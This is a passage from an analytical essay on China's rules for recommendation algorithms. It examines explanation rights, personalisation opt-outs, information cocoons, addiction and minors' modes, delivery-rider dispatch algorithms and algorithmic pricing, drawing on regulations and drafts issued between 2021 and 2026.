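Toner expected the right to an explanation to be hard to enforce because methods for explaining algorithms were still immature. Europeans had long argued, without resolution, over a similar right under their General Data Protection Regulation. ChinaTalk's author had run into the technical problem while working on a program to predict where a tour operator's customers would want to travel next. The engineers said that even the team would be unable to explain a machine-learning version.

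The Douyin employee told Chen that the company could not put the algorithm online unless it was controllable. But a company can control an algorithm without being able to explain each of its choices. For example, some users quarrel in the comments under videos of families kowtowing to their elders at New Year. If surveys and feedback show that people dislike such videos, Douyin recommends fewer of them, but it may still be unable to explain why a particular clip comes next in one person's feed. Explanations are easier where people wrote the rule. The employee said that when a post breaks Douyin's community code, the company tells the user which provision it broke.

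The final rules also make it harder to demand an explanation. Suppose a woman sells tea through short videos and her views collapse overnight. Under the draft, she could demand an explanation if she believed the algorithm had seriously affected her interests, and the platform had to improve or remedy the situation. Under the final rules, the platform owes her an explanation only if the algorithm actually had a major effect, which she would struggle to prove without the explanation. The final rules also replace the remedy with liability "according to law", so she has to find a law that makes the platform liable.

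Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives users a right to ask about automated decisions that have a major effect on them. Article 22 of the final rules requires platforms to run an appeals channel and set their own time limits for replying. Under Article 30 of the final rules, which had no counterpart in the draft, anyone may report a breach to the authorities, who must deal with the report promptly.

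### What users found behind the switch

By the time the rules took effect on 1 March 2022, the main internet companies had added ways to turn off personalisation. Xiong, who knew what to look for, still needed a fair amount of time to find the settings in several major apps.

Xiong then tried the opt-out on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. According to CSIS's translation of Xiong's account, the "Select" page now showed at most three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept reappearing, and the first page sometimes contained the same item twice. Nothing from Zhihu's "Hot List", its most visited content, ever appeared there. Xiong suspected that the company was deliberately limiting the page's content to drive users back to personalisation. This was one person's rough count on one app, and a carelessly built feature could produce similar results. But the suspicion is reasonable,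 because Zhihu could have filled the page from the Hot List without using personal data. Even so, the rules do not require the unpersonalised version of a service to meet any standard of quality.

Some loss of quality is hard to avoid, and an experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform indicates how large it can be. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is dated January 2020, about nineteen months before the draft, so it measured the effect of a simulated rule, not the CAC's. The later journal version gives the number of customers as 555,800. According to a 2023 account of the same title from USC Marshall, the business school where Sun then taught, half the participants formed a control group, whose home-page recommendations drew on demographics and on past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other half, the system ignored all personal data.

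CKGSB (2024), Sun's current business school, reports that without personal data, the click-through rate fell by 75.3 percent, page views by 33.6 percent and the value of sales by 81.1 percent. The range of products on the home page shrank from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took 90 percent of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 percent of their sales value and leading sellers lost 79 percent. The 79 percent figure is hard to reconcile with USC Marshall's statement that the restriction did not significantly affect large, well-known merchants. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer users and people from smaller cities and towns.

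Four of the 2020 version's five authors worked at Alibaba, which stood to lose from a strict rule. Random assignment still makes the comparison strong evidence of what happens when a platform removes personalisation for everyone. It is weaker evidence about a voluntary opt-out, because people who opt out may care less about recommendations than the average shopper.

Toner predicted that few people would switch off personalisation on Douyin, because recommendations are central to enjoying the app. The Alibaba figures make that more plausible, but platforms do not appear to have published how many users opt out. The closest evidence is about newer controls, which officials pressed companies to build after 2024.

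### The campaign against information cocoons

In November 2024, regulators launched a campaign against algorithm problems on major platforms, including the "information cocoons" that the *People's Daily* website had criticized in 2017. Xiong traces the term to *Infotopia*, a 2006 book by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thought people created these cocoons themselves by choosing only what pleased them.

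Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that Douyin responded by adding a tool that lets users review what they have recently watched and change their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, launched a similar tool and an "Explore More" button for leaving the cocoon in one click. According to the CAC, Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili also improved their controls. Unlike the opt-out, these tools leave personalisation on and let users adjust it. Douyin's tool partly resolves Toner's doubt about whether the company could present a viewing record in a usable form.

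In May 2025 a CAC official complained of "ineffective use of features" and low-quality recommendations, and promised regular inspections. Sixteen months later, Wang and Zhang (2026), two researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, found in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* that platforms generally kept the controls deep in their settings menus and almost never advertised them. They describe use as extremely low but give no figure. They also report that users get only a "one-day trip" outside the information cocoon, because the algorithm soon narrows the feed again unless they react strongly to the new material.

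This is compatible with the sleep-reminder experiment of Luo and colleagues, in which a week of unfamiliar clips changed feeds for much longer than a week because many viewers turned out to like them. A button that shows people something new may therefore have a lasting effect when they discover that they like it, and very little effect when it shows them material they ought to like but don't.

Wang and Zhang want platforms to promote the controls every year with pop-ups and start-up screens, and independent bodies to rank how easy the controls are to find. They also want platforms to put authoritative science sources on a "whitelist" and give them an initial advantage when ranking content. The whitelist is closer to the duty to promote approved content than to user choice, because users would have no say in which sources are on it.

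Regulators were still adding to the rules in 2026. In June, seven departments called for more transparent platform algorithms, according to Yicai's *七部门：推动平台算法透明化* (2026). In July, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a second round of comments, due by 2 August, on its rewrite of the State Council regulation on internet information services. According to the agency's summary, the draft adds a section on "intelligent information services", meaning internet services that use AI, and bars providers from forcing users to use them. If that covers search, a company with an AI-ranked search engine might also have to offer plain keyword search.

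## Addiction, minors, workers and prices

Articles 8, 16, 17 and 18 of the CAC's draft applied regardless of the settings a user had chosen. Article 8 required providers to check their algorithms regularly. In DigiChina's translation, it also barred models that "go against public order and good customs", such as those leading users to addiction or "high-value consumption". Article 16 barred providers from using recommendation algorithms to lead minors to online addiction and required them to offer modes and services suited to minors. Neither article defined addiction. The Chinese word, 沉迷, is an everyday term for being excessively absorbed in something and covers much more than a clinical disorder.

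### What makes an algorithm addictive

On the DigiChina panel, Toner asked how Article 8 could fit with Douyin, whose algorithm serves video after video to keep people on the app. Read literally, the ban might outlaw Douyin's main product. The CAC probably did not mean that, so a regulator would need a way to tell an addictive feed from one that people simply enjoy.

Time spent is the easiest thing to measure because the platform already logs it, but longer viewing isn't necessarily worse. A retired man who watches three hours of opera a day may be more content than a student who watches for ninety minutes at 2 a.m. Some of that time also has nothing to do with the algorithm. To isolate the algorithm's effect, a regulator would have to compare users of the personalised feed with similar users of an unpersonalised one.

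Officials have sometimes avoided having to define addiction by limiting hours instead. Three days after the CAC published its draft, China's press and publication authority restricted minors to one hour of online games a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Such a limit is easy to check, but it would be hard to impose on adults watching videos.

Inspectors could instead look for design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, but these belong to the app's interface, and Article 8 covered "algorithmic models". The closest equivalent inside a model is its target, the quantity that engineers train it to increase. Company documents would show whether a model ranks clips only by expected viewing time or also uses satisfaction surveys. Banning viewing time as a target would affect most of the industry, however, because so many services use it.

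Article 8 uses the verb 诱导 ("induce" or "lure"), which suggests that intent matters. But the platform in the sleep-reminder experiment would have passed a test of intent, because it was trying to get people to bed and increased late-night use instead.

Harm, such as lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down, is closest to what people usually mean by addiction. Platforms see little of it directly, and researchers would need surveys and months of follow-up to establish it. A more workable approach would use the draft's duty to check algorithms regularly. If a company's review found that a model was keeping a group of users awake night after night, and the company left it running, a regulator could act without proving what the engineers had intended. But the CAC did not specify what companies should look for, and a company that did not examine night-time use would miss the problem.

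The final rules, in Creemers and Webster's version, replaced "high-value" consumption with "excessive" consumption. The new word fits the problem better. A rich customer's 50,000-yuan watch is a high-value purchase but perhaps not an excessive one, while a waiter who gives 3,000 yuan a month to livestreamers may be spending far too much. But "excessive" is also harder to apply, because a platform cannot judge excess without knowing what a person can afford, which would require collecting more personal data.

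The final rules also changed the standard from "public order and good customs" to "laws and regulations or ethics and morals". Chinese courts already used the earlier phrase to void contracts, so it had some settled meaning. "Ethics and morals" has less, though the final rules also require companies to set up ethics reviews, where they could at least consider what it means.

### Minors' modes and the 2026 draft

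The CAC attached a direct fine to Article 8 but left breaches of the minors' article to other laws. Article 8 still protected minors, since they are also users. The Law on the Protection of Minors, whose revised version took effect in June 2021, already banned services that lure minors into addiction. It allowed fines of up to 1 million yuan, or up to ten times the illegal income once that income reached 1 million yuan.

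Later rules mostly regulate the minors' mode, a version of an app that limits children's hours, functions and content. *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* (Fang, Wu and Yang, 2026) traces how the mode began as a voluntary experiment by platforms and became a legal requirement. The State Council's regulation on protecting minors online, which the law firm Han Kun dates to 2024, is part of that change. Using a 2025 survey of minors' internet use, Fang and colleagues found problems with the modes' content, technical protections and design. They want the modes to go from being tools against addiction to being services with AI-based personal recommendations. That would give children a better reason to stay in the mode, but it would also bring back the technique that made the ordinary feed so absorbing.

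Article 16 had forbidden pushing content that might lead minors to "harmful tendencies", without saying what these were. In early 2026, eight authorities issued a classification of information that may affect minors' health, in force from 1 March, as Li (2026) reports in *China's cyberspace regulators announce measures for protection of minors*. In February, authorities adopted measures for identifying platforms that have many users who are minors and a significant impact on them. The criteria include usage patterns, spending and past incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on measures for identification of internet*. A test for addiction would need these kinds of data, but regulators use them here to decide which platforms carry extra duties.

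On 18 September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a 25-article draft State Council regulation on minors' internet use. It would rank above the 2021 rules. Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026) reports more than 200 million Chinese internet users aged 6 to 19. Comments closed on 17 October, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

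In the 2026 minors' draft, Article 4 bars providers from offering minors services that induce addiction, and Article 8 bars algorithmic models that induce emotional dependence, addiction or excessive consumption. The CAC again left addiction undefined and set direct fines for only one of the two bans.

| Clause | Protects | Forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft, Article 8 | All users | Models that lead to addiction or high-value consumption | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan |
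| Final rules, Article 8 | All users | Models that lead to addiction or excessive consumption | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan, unless another law applies |
| 2021 draft, Article 16; final rules, Article 18 | Minors | Using recommendation to lead to online addiction | Left to other laws |
| 2026 minors' draft, Article 4 | Minors | Services that induce addiction | Fine of 100,000–1 million yuan, or 1–10 times illegal income of 1 million or more |
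| 2026 minors' draft, Article 8 | Minors | Models that induce emotional dependence, addiction or excessive consumption | Left to other laws |

The gap is narrow in practice because a regulator that objected to an addictive feed could treat the whole feed as a service and apply Article 4. The fines follow the scale in the Law on the Protection of Minors, so the maximum, in place since 2021, would not change.

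The larger change is in Article 5, which lets under-16s use video, games, social networking and some AI services only through a minors' mode. If a 15-year-old was watching Douyin's ordinary feed, a regulator would no longer have to decide whether the feed was addictive, because the company should have switched the account to the minors' mode. The regulator would still have to decide this for a 17-year-old, because the ban on addictive services covers 16- and 17-year-olds but the CAC only encourages minors' modes for them.

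Protecting minors depends on knowing which users are children. A twelve-year-old who borrows a grandparent's phone is using an account in an adult's name. The 2026 minors' draft lists identity documents, one-off face checks and behaviour patterns among the ways to recognise minors. Recognising children by their behaviour would mean analysing adults' behaviour as well.

Zheng Ning, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026), called that draft highly practical and praised its arrangements for algorithm management. Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) lists algorithm-induced addiction among the new problems the CAC is addressing, although the CAC had proposed banning it five years earlier. In 2021 Creemers described the rules as paternalistic about the morality of online services, in a way largely absent from Europe and the United States. That contrast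 has weakened, as several countries now restrict social media for under-16s, according to Caixin, and the CAC cites this trend as a reason for its new draft.

### Riders and the dispatch algorithm

The clause on workers began with "Delivery Workers Trapped in the System", an article published in September 2020 by *Renwu*, a magazine run by a state-owned publisher. The article drew on dozens of interviews with riders, company employees and academics. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes its findings and what followed. Meituan and Ele.me together controlled almost 98 percent of food delivery and used algorithms to assign orders and set delivery times. Riders sped and ran red lights to avoid heavy fines for lateness. The recommended routes sometimes sent them against the traffic or through walls.

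The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* repeats older accident figures from Chengdu, where 155 delivery riders were injured or killed in the first seven months of 2018, about five a week. The figures show that the work was dangerous but do not separate the effect of the algorithm's deadlines from the ordinary risks of riding a scooter in traffic.

Delivery deadlines can tighten when a system bases them on recent delivery times. Suppose the average is 30 minutes and the system sets that as the limit. Riders who fear a fine jump red lights, and the average falls to 27. The system then makes 27 minutes the new limit, and riders have to break more rules to meet it.

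The companies responded the day after publication. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers agree to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as passing the problem to the customer. Public anger continued. In January 2021, an Ele.me driver set himself on fire after the company withheld 5,000 yuan in wages. Meanwhile, police detained workers who tried to organise strikes.

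In July 2021, the market regulator, the CAC and five other bodies told platforms to assess riders using a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) with looser time limits, rather than the "strictest algorithm". Eight departments also issued broader guidance that year on workers in new forms of employment. Article 17 of the CAC's August draft required platforms to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders, pay, working time, and rewards and penalties, and to protect workers' rights and interests. DigiChina's English version renders the allocation of orders as "platform sign-on and allocation" and omits the penalties.

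The August draft already included protections for workers. Article 20 of the final rules added only an explicit mention of their rights to pay, rest and holidays, which Sheehan and Du mistakenly attribute to the draft.

Neither version specifies how long a delivery should take, what a rider should earn or what a "perfected" algorithm is. The reliance on other laws for penalties was an even bigger weakness, because Chinese labour law mainly protects employees and many riders did not clearly count as employees. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar quoted in Legal Daily's *以人为本助力劳动者走出算法之“困”* (2026), considers this mismatch the root of platform workers' problems.

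In its public entry in the CAC's registry, Meituan stated that it calculates four possible delivery times and displays the longest. Ele.me wrote that it would not use the minimum time and explained how riders could request more time in difficult conditions. An employee at one of the companies told Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. This is evidence that the companies changed their algorithms, but not that riders became safer. Even the longest of four estimates may be too short if all four are based on records of hurried riders.

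The Next Web is much more negative about the results, writing that platforms implemented the eight departments' guidance narrowly and that delivery times kept shrinking. It gives no series of delivery times, but reports that a rider in Hangzhou died in September 2024 after working 18-hour days.

### The 2026 rules on platform work

In 2026, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued labour rules for the more than 200 million people in gig work. According to The Next Web, platforms must pay at least the local minimum wage and negotiate maximum working hours with unions or workers' representatives. When a worker reaches the limit, the app must stop sending orders. Unless companies pool their records of hours, this may help less, because a rider could switch to a competitor's app. The target for standardising labour practices is 2027, but the published text is vague about enforcement.

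Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about the algorithms that set pay and assign tasks, negotiate if a union asks, and supply the necessary information. The Next Web calls this collective bargaining over the algorithm. The term should be used carefully in China, where the only legal unions belong to a federation under Party leadership and riders have gone to jail for organising on their own. Even so, an official union with access to the pay formula could learn things that are not in the CAC's public registry.

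On 8 October 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published the most detailed text so far, a 54-article draft open for comment until 8 November. Xinhua describes it as the first departmental rule to extend labour protections to people whom a platform manages but does not fully employ. These workers would receive a written agreement, and anyone who met the test for employment would receive a labour contract. The measures would not cover people who run their own business through a platform.

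The ministry's draft makes the "moderate algorithm" of July 2021 a general principle and partly specifies what it requires. Platforms could not use markedly abnormal data as a general performance target. In the earlier example, this would stop platforms from basing every rider's target on the delivery times of a few reckless riders. It would help much less if most riders were speeding, because fast deliveries would then be normal.

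Other provisions are easier to check:

- Pay could not fall below the local minimum wage after deducting the cost of equipment that workers supply themselves.
- Workers would get a suitable rest after four hours of continuous work.
- A person would have to answer complaints about pay, hours, ratings or account bans within 48 hours.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) adds that platforms would have to explain the basic principles of their algorithms to workers and have a person review any decision to ban an account or stop sending someone orders. A rider would thus have a stronger claim to human review than a video maker who loses their audience.

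China Youth Daily's *“不完全劳动关系”纳入保障* (2026) reports that unions could supervise algorithms and government departments could review whether the algorithms are reasonable. Huang Kun, a researcher at a labour institute, approves of limiting these powers to workplace rules and not extending them to the rest of a company's technology. However, the text would be a joint departmental rule, so it would be subject to the same low cap on fines that constrained the CAC.

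### Prices and older users

Article 18 of the CAC's draft barred providers from using algorithms to impose "unreasonable" differences in prices or other trading conditions based on consumers' preferences, trading habits and similar characteristics. Many Chinese shoppers already suspected that platforms did this. On the DigiChina panel, Triolo explained that platforms used personal data, without customers' knowledge, to estimate the most each would pay. People who had bought the same product before, owned an expensive phone or had a history of heavy spending could end up paying more.

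The CAC did not define "unreasonable". If an app charges a regular guest 450 yuan for a hotel room and a new customer 400, it might be exploiting the regular guest's loyalty or offering an ordinary introductory discount. A higher taxi fare at rush hour seems permissible, since it depends on the time, not the passenger. A coupon sent only to hesitant shoppers is harder to judge, because everyone sees the same list price but some people pay less. An app might also show expensive hotels first to people with expensive phones while charging everyone the same prices. Article 18 would probably not cover that, though in an extreme case the ban on leading users to high-value consumption might.

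Proving that a company adjusts prices to the customer is also difficult. Two friends comparing screens may see different prices because one looked a minute later. A regulator could ask the company to run its pricing model twice for the same room at the same moment, changing only the phone model. If the price rose from 388 to 428 yuan, the phone would account for the extra 40. The regulator would still have to decide whether the difference was reasonable.

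As Creemers noted, the Personal Information Protection Law also banned unreasonable differences in algorithmic pricing. Article 18 therefore added little beyond naming the characteristics that companies might use, and it relied on other laws for penalties. The final rules kept the ban as Article 21 but changed the protected interest from consumers' "lawful rights and interests" to their "fair trading rights".

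The August draft had no clause on older users. Article 19 of the final rules requires providers to consider older users' needs when travelling, seeking medical care, shopping and dealing with official business, and to offer services suited to them. Providers must also monitor for telecom and online fraud. The article sets no age threshold for elderly users and no standard for a suitable service. A ride-hailing app with large type and a single button would be easy to judge. A feed that keeps showing a lonely 70-year-old livestreams selling overpriced but legal health supplements would be much harder. It may involve no fraud, and Article 19 does not mention addiction or overspending, so a regulator would have to rely on Article 8 and show that the purchases were excessive.
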